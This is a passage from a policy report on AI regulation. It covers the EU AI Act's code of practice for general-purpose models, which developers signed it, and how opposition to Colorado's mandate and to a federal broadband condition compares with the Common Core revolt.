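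The European Union supplements a binding law with a voluntary code of practice. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security that explain how to meet these requirements. A developer that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

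Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, although Google said it worried the code could slow AI development in Europe.

Refusing did not release Meta from any legal duty. It has to prove its compliance by other means, and the European Commission said that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. The Act gave the Commission no power to fine these developers until August 2026, so it is too early to know whether refusing will cost Meta money.

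The arrangement gives companies a stronger reason to adopt the code than Texas gives them to adopt the NIST framework. A Texas company that ignores the framework gives up a defence it may never need, whereas a developer in Europe must comply with the Act regardless, and following the code is usually the easier way to do so. Weakening the code would leave the Act's duties in place, so a company that wants fewer duties has to lobby against the Act itself.

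### Which route met the most opposition

The broadband condition drew the widest opposition of any measure discussed here, mostly from public officials. Governors, attorneys general and senators have staff who read draft bills, and they have a direct interest in both the money and their states' powers. Ordinary voters were much less visibly involved than in the Common Core revolt. Because the condition promoted no standard, the opposition is evidence of how states react to federal conditions but not of whether people resent AI frameworks.

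Colorado's mandate faced narrower opposition than the Common Core did. The federal government and the companies that would have borne the costs opposed it, and the Colorado officials responsible for the law did not want to defend it in its original form. This was enough to remove the standards without a public campaign, whereas most states kept much of the Common Core's content through several years of protest.

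The Texas defence and the disclosure duties in California and New York have met less resistance and are apparently still on the books, as is Montana's infrastructure law. All four laws require less of companies than Colorado's did, or apply to fewer companies. But they all date from 2025 or later, and the federal list of onerous laws, if Commerce ever publishes it, could still include the disclosure duties.
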